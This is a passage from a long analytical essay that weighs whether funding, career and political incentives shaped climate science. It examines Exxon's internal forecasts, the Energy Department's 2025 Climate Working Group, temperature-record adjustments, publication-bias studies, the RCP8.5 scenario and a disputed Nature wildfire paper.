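| Global cooling | 1977: carbon dioxide would make the planet hotter than at any time in 150,000 years | 2001: in the 1970s "people were concerned about global cooling" |
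| Whether models are any use | 1982: 600 ppm would bring 1.3°C more warming than 450 ppm | 2015: nobody really knows the difference, as models "simply are not that good" |
| When human influence would be detectable | 1979–1985: around the year 2000, give or take five years | 2004: uncertainties still limit judgements about "the human role in recent climate change" |

A 1988 Exxon memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. This is close to a written plan to mislead. The uncertainty was real, and a company may mention it, but Exxon's own scientists had not treated it as a reason to doubt that warming would come. Their forecasts had about the same margin of error as academic forecasts, and none included the possibility that humans would cause no warming.

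Some of the company's statements are easier to defend than others. In 2000 it said that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. This was one-sided but not absurd, because its own scientists had expected an answer between about 1995 and 2005. That defence no longer held by 2013, when the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, was still calling the main causes of climate change uncertain. The company also said that the IPCC's 1995 finding of a human influence on climate was "not peer-reviewed". According to Supran (2024), in *Written Testimony submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee On The Budget*, the finding had been peer-reviewed, and the company's chief climate scientist had contributed to that IPCC report. If so, somebody at the company knew the claim was false.

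Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in a 1999 merger, denies that it misled anyone. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, told a congressional committee in 2021 that its public statements had always been "consistent with the general consensus in the scientific community". Supran replies that most of them were inconsistent with even the company's own research, and counts at least 45 advertisements and other statements between 1996 and 2017 that contradicted mainstream science. The company has also accused Supran and Oreskes of producing "manufactured" science for a political campaign.

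The researchers have a stake in the dispute. Supran and Oreskes have advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in those companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the study by Supran and colleagues. That is a good reason to check which quotations they chose. It matters much less for the forecasts, because both the documents and the temperature records are public.

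The company therefore told the public things that its own scientists had given it good reason to think were wrong, which is slanting at the very least. Whether any one executive lied is harder to establish. Exxon's managers circulated the 1982 forecast widely, but the recipients didn't necessarily believe it, and some executives may have persuaded themselves that the academics and their own staff were mistaken. Proof would require a private message in which the person who made the public statement admitted knowing better. A company can deceive people without such a message existing, if its scientists write one thing, its publicists write another, and nobody feels responsible for the difference.

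Exxon did not keep its science secret from specialists, because five of the 12 documents with projections were papers in the scientific literature. The accuracy of the forecasts is evidence for the models that produced them, but only for average temperature. It does not show how much harm the warming will do, which is what the sceptics who advised the US government in 2025 mainly disputed.

### The Energy Department's five authors

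The members of Energy Secretary Chris Wright's Climate Working Group were Judith Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin, the atmospheric scientist John Christy, the meteorologist Roy Spencer and the economist Ross McKitrick. The Energy Department published their report on 29 July 2025, the same day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 *endangerment finding*. Federal limits on emissions depended on this ruling that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare.

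The draft outline began with the ways people affect the climate, which it did not deny. It went on to question how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, how well models reproduce recent decades, how confidently researchers can attribute warming to human activity, and whether extreme weather in the United States is getting worse. It also had a chapter on how carbon dioxide benefits plants.

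In August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, two campaigning organisations, sued the Department of Energy over the secrecy of its climate working group. American law requires federal advisory committees to meet openly, have balanced membership and make their documents public. *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* (Clark, 2025) reported that December that the government had stopped contesting the claim that it had broken these rules. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled against the government in a four-page order, according to Energy Central's *DOE's climate warming FACA fiasco*. The judgment established that the group had given the department policy advice and had not merely exchanged facts, as the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the plaintiffs, describes in *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working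 Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026). The ruling concerned procedure and has no bearing on whether the report's scientific claims are true.

The lawsuit also forced the government to hand over more than 100,000 pages of records. The plaintiffs first published a selection of about 700, and the rest have been online since March 2026, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Records of Trump Administration's Illegal "Climate Working Group" Available Online* (2026). Anyone who suspects that opponents picked the most damaging pages can therefore check the rest, which was not possible with the East Anglia emails.

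Travis Fisher, who had joined the department temporarily from the Cato Institute, organised the group. In emails published by the Environmental Defense Fund, he told the authors that their task was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding, and sent them extracts from the Clean Air Act to help them choose topics. He also promised not to change the substance of what they wrote, and suggested that their introduction acknowledge that the work would inform the EPA's decision. Officials chose the people and the question, but these emails contain no sign that they dictated the answers. They had little need to, since all five authors had long been known for doubting the mainstream view.

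The authors' messages to each other suggest that they believed what they were saying. Spencer complained that other sceptics had been "fawning" over a calculation by two physicists, William Happer and William van Wijngaarden, even though its estimate of the direct effect of doubling carbon dioxide agreed with mainstream climate models. His private views were more sceptical than the outline. He objected to the assumption that climate changes only when the planet's balance of incoming and outgoing radiation changes, but he was willing to leave out this objection if the report could show that human influence did little harm anyway.

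They also wrote like advocates. Spencer hoped the report would create enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to undermine the endangerment finding, and warned that "if we treat all studies the same, we lose the war", since mainstream scientists would always publish more. DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, quotes both remarks in *Trump EPA Abandons Climate Working Group Report in Endangerment Finding Repeal*. A dissenter who thinks journals favour the mainstream has some reason not to judge by the number of papers, but someone who has already decided which side must win is badly placed to judge which studies deserve more weight.

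On 8 July Koonin suggested asking the National Academies to review the report, and Curry agreed. McKitrick talked them out of it. He wrote that the Academies had never treated climate change in "anything like a fair or objective manner" and predicted that their president would choose a headline first and then find authors to support it. Two decades earlier, Jones had refused to send data to McIntyre, McKitrick's frequent co-author, because "he'll distort and misuse them". McKitrick and Jones each turned down a check because they expected the checker to act in bad faith. They may have been sincere, but they gave up the best way to persuade people who did not already agree with them.

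Fisher instead sent the report to eight reviewers from the department and its laboratories, and asked them to finish by the end of Monday 21 July. Two days before the deadline, after reading only the first set of comments, he wrote to the authors that "most comments will be rejected" and that they would have the final say, according to emails in a second batch published by the Environmental Defense Fund. He later changed the preface to stop calling the eight "peer reviewers". The department's press release still promoted an "internal peer-review period", according to E&E News' *DOE sees bigger role for climate contrarians, records show*. The preface was accurate but the press release was misleading, because in ordinary peer review an editor can refuse to publish, whereas here the authors could overrule every objection.

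The group's attitude to freedom of information was much like Jones's. Its members mostly used personal email accounts, and in an August message headed "keeping it to ourselves" Koonin reminded them that the public could request anything they sent to the department's addresses. The journalist Friedman reported that they met in secret more than a dozen times. Several senators said in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that the group had set out to manufacture "a false narrative". The emails show secrecy, selective argument and a wish to win, but not that the group's members privately believed the mainstream was right.

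More than 85 scientists published a 435-page critique, and some of them said that the report had misrepresented their own studies. The economist Richard Tol, who contributed to the critique, had told Curry that the report was "Not your best work". Spencer was surprised and wrote that he had thought Tol was on "our side". Outsiders can check whether the report misrepresented a study by reading the study, so the critique is more useful than the emails for judging whether the report was sound.

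McKitrick told DeSmog that the authors had fully answered the department's internal reviewers, and that the lawsuit had prevented them from replying to the public comments or issuing a revised report. A lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund said that they had rejected much of the reviewers' criticism and had made no substantive changes. Both accounts can be true, since authors can answer an objection without accepting it. McKitrick also said that the group had not been involved in the EPA's rulemaking. That may be true in the narrow sense that its members did not draft the rule, but in April 2025 Fisher told them that the EPA would wait for their work and use it, and that McKitrick had suggested closer coordination with the agency's lawyers.

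In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and stated that it "is not relying on" the group's report, partly because of concerns commenters had raised about the draft. That decision does not show the report was wrong, since an agency expecting to defend its rule in court has good reason to drop a document from an unlawful committee. But it removed the group's reason for rushing to finish the report in about two months.

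## Whether the finding of human-caused warming depends on incentives

The emails and memos cannot show whether climate scientists would have agreed that human emissions are the main cause of recent warming even if that were untrue. "Main cause" means more than half, but the IPCC's 2021 assessment attributed about all of the warming to people. Its best estimate was that people had caused 1.07°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, and the observed warming over that period was 1.06°C.

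Each of the six tests of an incentive explanation can be given a multiplier, as agreement was. A result doubles an outsider's odds on the claim if it is twice as likely when emissions are the main cause of warming as when scientists agree only because of rewards. These multipliers are rough judgements, and anyone who finds them too high can use lower ones.

### Who gains from the finding

Agencies and programme managers gain from a serious problem, and Curry thinks governments wanted a consensus on which to base a treaty. But the finding is expensive for many governments. Delegates from member countries, including Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters, approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. In 2021 they approved a summary that described human influence on the warming as "unequivocal".

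Government money has also paid for the best-known data produced by sceptics. John Christy and Roy Spencer, both members of Wright's group, run a satellite temperature series at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH). According to UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (2026), all their climate research funding comes from federal and state grants or contracts, and none from oil or coal companies.

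A critic can fairly answer that diplomats may weaken a summary but do not do the research, and that the example of two established sceptics with a long-running dataset does not show that a newcomer with their views would get a grant. The everyday rewards probably favour the finding, although the greatest reward would go to whoever overturned it. Since there are rewards for both supporting and overturning the finding, this test leaves the odds about the same.

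### Money from people who might prefer another answer

Around 2009 the Berkeley physicist Richard Muller found problems in earlier studies that made him doubt whether the planet was warming. He and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to recalculate the temperature record. One of its largest early grants, $150,000, came from the foundation of Charles Koch, whose company refines oil, according to the National Association of Scholars' *After Climate Research, Physicist Richard Muller Says "Call Me a Converted Skeptic"*. Berkeley Earth's *Financial Support* also lists the US Department of Energy, a fund created by Bill Gates and the foundation of a natural gas association as donors.

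*The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (Muller, 2012) reported that the land had warmed by about 1.4°C in 250 years, that earlier estimates of the rate were right, and that humans were "almost entirely the cause". The funding evidently did not produce the opposite answer, but it is doubtful that anyone was trying to get one. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Foundation Statement on Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature Project* (2017) says that its grant recipients have full control over their findings, and Muller told a television interviewer that the foundation was not upset by his. A drug company that can shelve a disappointing trial has much more influence than a funder on those terms. It is also not obvious which answer the gas association would have preferred, since gas competes with coal and emits less carbon dioxide.

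BP's funding of Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative is similarly ambiguous. *Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative and BP End 25-Year Partnership* (Opperman, 2025) reports that BP paid for 25 years while the researchers decided how to spend the money. Internal documents show that BP had considered such partnerships as a way to promote gas as a "friend to renewables", so it wanted credibility and had little use for a denial of warming. Exxon's scientists provide clearer evidence, because they worked directly for a company that stood to lose from the finding and still projected about as much warming as academics did.

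Another comparison is between findings published under different governments. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said it would end about $4 million in funding for climate-related research at Princeton because the work did not fit the administration's priorities. Three months later the National Academies still published a review upholding the evidence that greenhouse gases are harmful. They paid for the review from two of their own endowments to keep it independent, and a Republican committee chairman called it "a blatant partisan act", as Zhang reported.

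Less than two years of hostile government is too short to show much about whether the finding depends on incentives. Grants usually last several years, so most papers published in 2026 come from projects proposed and funded earlier. Scientists may expect the policy to change again, and their colleagues' opinions, which matter for promotion, have not changed with the election. A useful comparison would follow researchers who trained and found jobs entirely under the new priorities, which would take a decade or more. The Exxon and Berkeley Earth findings together are perhaps twice as likely if emissions are the main cause of warming than if they are not, and the recent American cuts add almost no evidence.

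### Calculations older than the budgets

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5°C or 6°C. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, who worked for a US government laboratory, used one of the first computer models to put the figure at about 2°C. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the available models and settled on 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The basic prediction therefore came well before federal research spending doubled in the 1990s.

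When the early modellers projected warming, they weren't extrapolating from recent temperatures either. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* that in the 1970s people thought the world had been cooling for several decades.

The critics' best reply is that Arrhenius and Charney predicted warming but did not claim to have found it. In 1990 the IPCC thought that natural variability might explain the observed warming. It reported a discernible human influence in 1995, and in 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Agreement on attribution therefore formed during the decade when the funding doubled. Lindzen would add that scientists had depended on public fear since the late 1960s, which would apply to Charney's panel but not to Arrhenius.

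But the planet also warmed during the 1990s, and a human signal should become easier to detect as it grows. Exxon's scientists had expected it to become detectable around 2000. The IPCC's confidence kept rising after 2000, while research spending grew much more slowly. Given the dates, climate budgets can't have created the theory, but they could have protected it since. A multiplier of about 1.5 seems right.

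### Corrections to the thermometer record

The temperature record is an obvious place to look for distortion by incentives, because scientists adjust it by hand and by algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society's *Adjustment of climate data over time* explains why adjustments are necessary. At Port Lincoln in South Australia, the weather station moved from the coastal town to an airport several miles inland, where average temperatures were lower. Joining the two series without a correction would have produced a false cooling. Where possible, meteorologists run both sites at the same time for a while and compare the readings. Otherwise they compare each site with nearby stations, usually at least ten. They also keep the original readings.

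The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather compared the raw temperature readings with the adjusted ones in *How data adjustments affect global temperature records* (Hausfather, 2017) and found that the adjustments reduce the recorded warming since 1880. He has a stake in the matter, since he worked on the Berkeley Earth record.

| Record | Period | Effect of adjustments on the warming |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 1880–2016 | 16% more |
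| Ocean | 1880–2016 | 36% less |
| Land and ocean | 1880–2016 | over 20% less |
| Land and ocean | 1950–2016 | just under 10% more |
| Land and ocean | 1970–2016 | 4% more |

The correction to ocean temperatures matters most. Until about 1940, most sailors measured the sea's temperature by hauling up a bucket of water, which changed temperature on the way up. Ships then switched to measuring the water that cooled their engines, and the newer readings came out warmer. Scientists therefore raise the old readings by around 0.3°C, which reduces the estimated warming over the century. On land, about half of the corrections raise temperatures and half lower them.

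Critics often cite single weather stations. A commentary in the Adirondack Daily Enterprise, *Are recent temperature records as certain as we think* (2026), says that the raw readings from Indian Lake, New York, show a century of cooling, and that automated adjustments can spread one station's problems to its neighbours. Both can happen, but one station can't show the overall temperature trend.

Critics have a stronger objection. Emissions were small before 1940, so carbon dioxide can't easily explain a large warming in that period. By raising the old ocean readings, scientists reduced the early warming and made the temperature record more closely match the rise in carbon dioxide. A correction can therefore help a theory even when it reduces the total warming. A field could also easily stop looking for errors once the record looked right, as Lindzen suspects.

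The objection doesn't affect the period after 1970, when most of the warming occurred. Raw and adjusted readings for that period differ by 4%, and plausible doubts about buckets can't explain the rest of the warming. Several groups also adjust the data separately. Berkeley Earth, for example, splits a station's record wherever it finds a break and treats the pieces as different stations, but it takes its ocean data from the British record. This evidence is worth another 1.5, and would count for more if the groups didn't share most of their raw readings.

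### Three studies of publication bias

Journals could still distort the published evidence by choosing which papers to print. Three studies have looked for this bias and found conflicting results, partly because they measured different things.

Pat Michaels, then at the Cato Institute, sorted 13 months of climate items in *Science* and *Nature* by whether they made the outlook worse, better or neither, and counted 83 worse, 9 better and 23 neutral. He argued that if the current forecasts are unbiased, new research should be as likely to lower them as to raise them. In *Evidence for "Publication Bias" concerning Global Warming in Science and Nature* (Michaels, 2008), he calculated that a split this uneven had about 5 chances in 10 quadrillion of happening by chance.

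The imbalance is real, but the probability isn't meaningful. The calculation assumes that the 92 items with a direction are independent, although one discovery can produce a paper, a news story and a commentary. It also assumes that the earlier forecasts were right on average. If they were too mild, accurate research would mostly be "worse". Michaels, a long-standing critic, also sorted the items himself. His count is still good evidence that two prestigious magazines favor alarming news, as the critics' argument about attention predicts.

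Reckova and Irsova (2015), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Anthropogenic Climate Change*, collected 48 estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The estimates came from 16 studies and averaged 3.27°C. Reckova and Irsova reasoned that without publication bias, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly on both sides of the precise ones. Instead, nearly all the imprecise estimates were high, as if researchers had not reported the low ones. After correcting for this, they estimated a sensitivity of about 1.6°C, half the uncorrected average.

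Reckova and Irsova's test has a weakness that comes from the physics. Doubled carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, and climate sensitivity is that figure divided by the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. Suppose two teams each measure the heat shed to within 0.3 watts per square metre per degree. If one team gets 2.0, its sensitivity estimate is 1.9°C, with a range of 1.6°C to 2.2°C. If the other gets 0.8, its estimate is 4.6°C, with a range of 3.4°C to 7.4°C. High estimates are therefore less precise even if everybody publishes everything. Reckova and Irsova checked whether skewed estimates could explain their pattern and found no significant sign of it, but they had only 42 estimates. They also concede that they cannot identify the reasons for the bias.

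Even at their corrected figure of 1.6°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, humans would probably be the main cause of the warming. Carbon dioxide has risen by about half since pre-industrial times, which would eventually cause about 0.9°C of warming. That is about two-thirds of the 1.44°C that *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) reports for 2025. Some of the 0.9°C would not have happened yet. Methane and other greenhouse gases add to the warming, while particles from smoke and exhaust reduce it.

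*No evidence of publication bias in climate change science* (Harlos, Edgell and Hollander, 2016) has the most reassuring title of these studies but is the least relevant to whether humans cause warming. It examined 1,154 experimental results from 120 articles and found no sign that statistically insignificant results were missing, but all the articles were about how marine life responds to climate change. The Cato Institute was right to point this out and to stress the study's other findings. Authors put their largest effects in the abstract. In the most cited journals, the average effect was about twice as large in abstracts (5.27 standardised units) as in the body of the articles (2.65). The difference was much smaller in less cited journals (2.04 against 1.60).

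Reported effects also grew after the IPCC's 2007 report and shrank a little after the East Anglia emails. Authors might have been responding to the public mood, or the timing might be coincidence. Harlos and colleagues compared the sizes of effects without regard to their direction, so they could not tell whether journals preferred findings of harm to findings of benefit.

None of the three studies tested whether humans are causing the warming, so they don't make that finding any more or less likely. They are a good reason to discount striking results in abstracts, especially results about the damage from warming.

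### Forecasts and what followed

Hausfather and colleagues collected 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 and compared each with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten of the 17 met the standard used for Exxon's projections, four were too warm and three were too cool.

To allow for wrong guesses about emissions, Hausfather and colleagues then compared how much each model warmed for a given amount of trapped heat. By this measure, 14 of the 17 models were consistent with observations, two were too sensitive and one was not sensitive enough. The most famous failure was the middle scenario that James Hansen's group published in 1988, which overstated later warming by about 54%. Much of that error came from overestimating methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases.

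Critics can object that the allowance for emissions came after everyone knew which forecasts had missed. The allowance is reasonable, because a model cannot foresee a treaty or a recession, but the unadjusted score of 10 out of 17 is the better one to quote to a sceptic. Some early successes were also partly luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which inflated their warming estimates, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which lowered them, so the two errors roughly cancelled. The 17 projections are also not 17 independent tests, since they concern one planet and share much of their physics.

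Temperatures since then have not supported the critics. Patrick Michaels told Congress in 2010 that warming was clearly below the average IPCC forecast (*Testimony of Patrick J. Michaels to the Subcommittee on Energy and Environment*). Observations for 2025 nearly matched the central projection in the IPCC's latest assessment, according to Carbon Brief's *State of the climate*, though that projection was only four years old. November 2026 was the first month on record more than 2°C above pre-industrial levels, according to The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026). An exceptionally strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, has added to this year's heat, so one month proves little. The average for 2023 to 2026 is a better guide, and the EU's climate service expects it to exceed 1.5°C, as Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree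 Celsius warming threshold* (2026) reported.

A correct forecast of warming does not by itself show what caused it, but the 1967 model also predicted that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Satellites have since recorded a cooling stratosphere, though ozone loss accounts for part of this, mostly in the lower stratosphere.

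If emissions were not the main cause, the planet might have cooled, stayed level or warmed at some other rate, so its temperature would have matched these forecasts perhaps one time in ten. If emissions are the main cause, a match is likely, say eight times in ten, since the forecasters could still misjudge emissions. The match therefore multiplies the odds that emissions are the main cause by about 8, more than any of the other tests.

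### When sceptics check the numbers

Muller's team examined the sceptics' main objections one at a time. It found the same warming using rural stations alone, good and poor stations separately, and nearly all the available stations. Earlier groups had used fewer than a fifth of them. The team also replaced hand adjustments with an automated method. According to SourceWatch's *Berkeley Earth Project*, the blogger Anthony Watts had said he would accept the result but then resisted it.

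Muller's evidence on the cause is weaker than his evidence on the warming. He compared the temperature curve with solar activity, simple mathematical functions, population growth and carbon dioxide, and carbon dioxide fitted best. But many things rose over those 250 years, and Muller wrote that a good match does not prove causality. Curry, who had worked on the project, replied that nobody she listened to doubted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and that the real issue was whether human or natural causes dominate. On that issue, the forecasts and the cooling of the stratosphere are better evidence than the match Muller found.

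Scientists also found errors in the satellite series kept by Christy and Spencer, which for years showed much less warming than the thermometers and which critics of the consensus relied on. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel found that the satellites had been slowly losing height, which created a false cooling. Correcting for it added about 0.12°C per decade. In 2005 Wentz and Carl Mears found another mistake in the correction for satellites drifting to a different time of day. Christy and Spencer admitted this mistake in a letter to *Science*, according to RealClimate's *More satellite stuff* (2005). Their trend rose from 0.09°C to 0.12°C per decade, according to Skeptical Science.

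In 2015, however, Christy and Spencer introduced a new method that lowered their trend somewhat. Even so, *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026* (Spencer 2026) reports warming of 0.16°C per decade since 1979, or about three-quarters of a degree in all.

The critics' best reply is that mainstream scientists looked for errors in the one series they disliked. They may well have looked harder there, but the errors were real, since the people with the most reason to deny them accepted them. *Canada Summer Temperature Trends, 1900-2023* (Spencer) also makes a fair point about the models, arguing that the gap between modelled and observed trends remains whichever starting point one chooses for the graph. This concerns how much warming emissions cause. Hostile auditors confirmed the warming but did less to test its cause, so their agreement deserves a multiplier of about 3.

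### Multiplying the odds

The multipliers combine to 108, which would move an outsider from 50% to above 99%, or from 10% to about 92%. This overstates the evidence because the tests overlap. Berkeley Earth counts under both funders and auditors, and all the forecasts depend on the temperature records. Using only the forecasts and the audits gives a multiplier of 24, which would move the first outsider to 96% and the second to 73%.

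Someone who began at 10% would stay below 50% only if they thought all the evidence together multiplied the odds by less than 9, which in practice means treating the forecasts' success as mostly luck. An outsider could reasonably start far above 10%, and specialists also have direct measurements that these tests leave out. Rewards may have made agreement on attribution somewhat quicker or more uniform, but they are a poor explanation of why it exists.

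### How much warming is still to come

Scientists are less confident about climate sensitivity than about human-caused warming. Charney's range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C stayed almost unchanged for more than 30 years, and the IPCC was still using it in 2013. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C.

The newest climate models available for the IPCC's 2021 report gave sensitivities (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) from 1.8°C to 5.6°C, and several of the most sensitive ones exaggerated the warming that had already happened. Earlier reports had mostly averaged the models. In 2021 the assessors instead estimated sensitivity from several kinds of evidence, including past climates and the observed warming, and adjusted their temperature projections to fit. They scaled down the hottest models' projections, which they would have had little reason to do if they had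 wanted to cause alarm. A critic can fairly reply that the assessors also raised the bottom of the sensitivity range by 1°C, and that researchers who use the raw model average will still exaggerate future warming.

Some respected scientists think the IPCC's range is too low. Hansen argues that climate sensitivity is 4°C to 5°C and that the rate of warming has roughly doubled, according to Skeptical Science's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026*. Its writer made a separate forecast using only the long-term trend, El Niño and the temperatures so far this year, and got nearly the same figure for 2027 as Hansen. A record next year would therefore not settle the dispute.

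## Where rewards may have shaped climate research

How warm the planet gets depends on future emissions as well as on climate sensitivity, and no one can measure now how much coal people will burn in 2080. Climate modellers therefore begin with an *emissions scenario*, an assumed path of future greenhouse gas emissions. For about fifteen years they most often used RCP8.5, which assumed far more coal use than energy analysts now expect. Some critics think career rewards helped to keep it in use. Such an influence is more plausible for a scenario than for the finding that humans are warming the planet, because it takes decades to find out that a scenario was wrong.

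### A scenario with too much coal

RCP8.5 is named for the extra heat it assumes the planet will be trapping by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre, which is more than twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *RCP 8.5*, described a world that might produce it. The population reaches 12 billion, incomes grow slowly, clean energy improves little and governments adopt no climate policy. Energy demand nearly triples over the century, and coal use rises almost tenfold.

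Modellers normally start with assumptions about population, wealth and technology, work out the emissions, and then calculate the warming. But in the late 2000s they needed new scenarios quickly for the IPCC's 2013 report, so the organisers reversed the order. They picked four levels of trapped heat from the existing literature and gave them to climate modellers straight away, leaving other researchers to work out later what kind of society might produce each level. Those researchers published their work in 2017, about five years late. Pielke (2026), in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, calls the result a "plausibility vacuum", because in the meantime nobody had to ask whether the highest level made sense.

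RCP8.5 was the only one of the four scenarios that assumed no climate policy, so researchers tended to use it as the baseline when studying the effects of climate policy. The designers had warned against this, because each scenario came from a different model with different assumptions. They had also chosen RCP8.5 as a high case, and about 90% of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature had lower emissions. But Riahi and colleagues had called it a "relatively conservative business as usual case", and hundreds of later papers used "business as usual" without the qualification. Riahi later said he wished he had been clearer (Hausfather, 2019, *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*).

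The label mattered because researchers used the scenario to project floods, crop failures and economic losses, and readers took the results as a forecast. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) counted more than 8,500 papers published from January 2020 to mid-June 2021 that used RCP8.5 or its close successor, SSP5-8.5.

Pielke, a political scientist who has criticised RCP8.5 for years, gives several reasons why it lasted. It was the only no-policy option among the four scenarios, the IPCC emphasised what the literature emphasised, and modellers wanted results they could compare with older ones. He adds that for researchers whose careers depend on publication and visibility, it was "a feature not a flaw" that RCP8.5 gave the most striking results, which appealed to editors, reporters and university press offices. He and Ritchie say that none of this requires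 bad faith or a conspiracy. The energy analyst Michael Liebreich is harsher in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, but he accuses a group of social media pundits, not the scientists who ran the models, of caring more about keeping the climate movement on message than about academic integrity.

Modellers also had a technical reason to like a high-warming scenario. If rainfall in a region naturally varies by about 10% from decade to decade, and each degree of warming changes it by 4%, then 2°C of warming changes it by 8%, which could easily be chance. Warming of 5°C changes it by 20%, which stands out even in one model run, so modellers need fewer expensive supercomputer runs to detect it. For somebody studying how the atmosphere works, it hardly matters whether the scenario is likely.

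The career explanation and the technical one both predict heavy use of RCP8.5, so its popularity can't decide between them. If careers drove the choice, RCP8.5 should be more common in studies of damage sent to famous journals than in obscure papers on atmospheric physics. Pielke doesn't make this comparison. He points out that researchers have published about 7,500 papers using RCP8.5 since the start of 2025, long after the scenario's weaknesses were well known. But part of that is habit, because researchers who study subjects like crops usually take climate projections from archives, which are full of RCP8.5. Career incentives probably encouraged the scenario's misuse, but the shortcut and the careless label seem enough to have started it.

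### Never plausible or no longer plausible

In April 2026 the designers of the next set of climate scenarios dropped the highest-emissions one. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. They also wrote that plausibility is a subjective judgement.

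Pielke disputes the words "have become" because he says the scenario was never plausible. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he objects to three of its assumptions: that the world would use about five times its proven coal reserves, that people would turn coal into liquid fuel on a large scale to replace oil, and that solar panel prices would fall more slowly than they had for some fifty years. He thinks the official wording is convenient for the field because it turns a long-running mistake into a success for climate policy, and he notes that van Vuuren led the project that produced RCP8.5. This is an incentive explanation of the scenario's retirement, which he offers alongside his explanation of why it lasted so long. The same suspicion can apply to Pielke, who spent years calling for the retirement and now writes about it for paying subscribers.

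Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, stress that in 2011 global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade, clean energy was expensive and electric cars hardly existed. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. Then coal use levelled off and clean energy became cheap. Experts still disagreed in 2019, when one group put the chance of RCP8.5 at 5% among possible worlds without climate policy, while a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus gave a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100. It is hard to say that everyone should have known better when a Nobel laureate's study gave such a high estimate.

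The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Hausfather and colleagues agree that RCP8.5 was never the likely outcome and that many people wrongly presented it as one. They estimate that it would lead to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than present policies will. A fairer comparison is with the average no-policy scenario, which leads to about 3.5°C of warming, or 0.7°C more than present policies. So by their estimates, only about two-fifths of the apparent improvement is real, and the rest comes from starting with an unusually bad case. Pielke's objection about coal reserves seems strong for the later decades of the century, but it doesn't show that modellers in 2011 ignored something obvious, since Ritchie and his colleague Hadi Dowlatabadi did not publish their detailed criticism of the coal assumptions until 2017.

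The final versions of the scenarios came out in September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that the highest now leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.6°C to 4.9°C for the highest scenarios in the three previous generations. The modellers also dropped the idea of a no-policy baseline, so no scenario is now an obvious choice for the label "business as usual". High warming remains possible if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. The World Climate Research Programme, which oversees the work, warns in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that temperatures could still rise by more than 4°C by 2100.

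President Trump falsely announced in May that the IPCC, which he called the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee", had admitted that its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues explain that the IPCC assesses scenarios but does not create them. Pielke and Ritchie do blame it for presenting RCP8.5 as the single business-as-usual case, which helped to spread the error. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, now predicts that climate scientists will face strong political pressure to find larger changes from causes other than emissions. This forecast is useful because it gives a way to test the incentive explanation. If estimates of climate sensitivity rise over the next few years without much new evidence, his case will look stronger.

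### Writing for the journal

In August 2023 *Nature* published a paper in which Patrick Brown and his colleagues estimated that warming had made extremely rapid wildfire growth in California about 25% more frequent on average. A week later Brown, who now works at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems, wrote in The Free Press that he had left out other causes of wildfire because he wanted *Nature* to accept the paper.

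Brown gave his reasons at more length in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Social Feedback Loops That Constrain Climate Science*. He says it is more prudent for a researcher to ask how climate change makes wildfires worse than to ask how much it affects them compared with other factors. He doesn't think one such choice distorts anything, but he thinks the literature as a whole becomes slanted if nearly all prominent papers make it.

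Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, replied that the journal has no preferred narrative. She said that reviewers had raised the missing causes and that Brown's team had argued against including them. His co-author Steven Davis said that nobody knew whether the journal would have rejected a different paper. Both replies weaken Brown's claim about what the editors wanted, but neither contradicts his account of his own behaviour. Scientists who believe that editors want bad news will write to suit that preference, and the literature will lean that way even if the editors don't have it.

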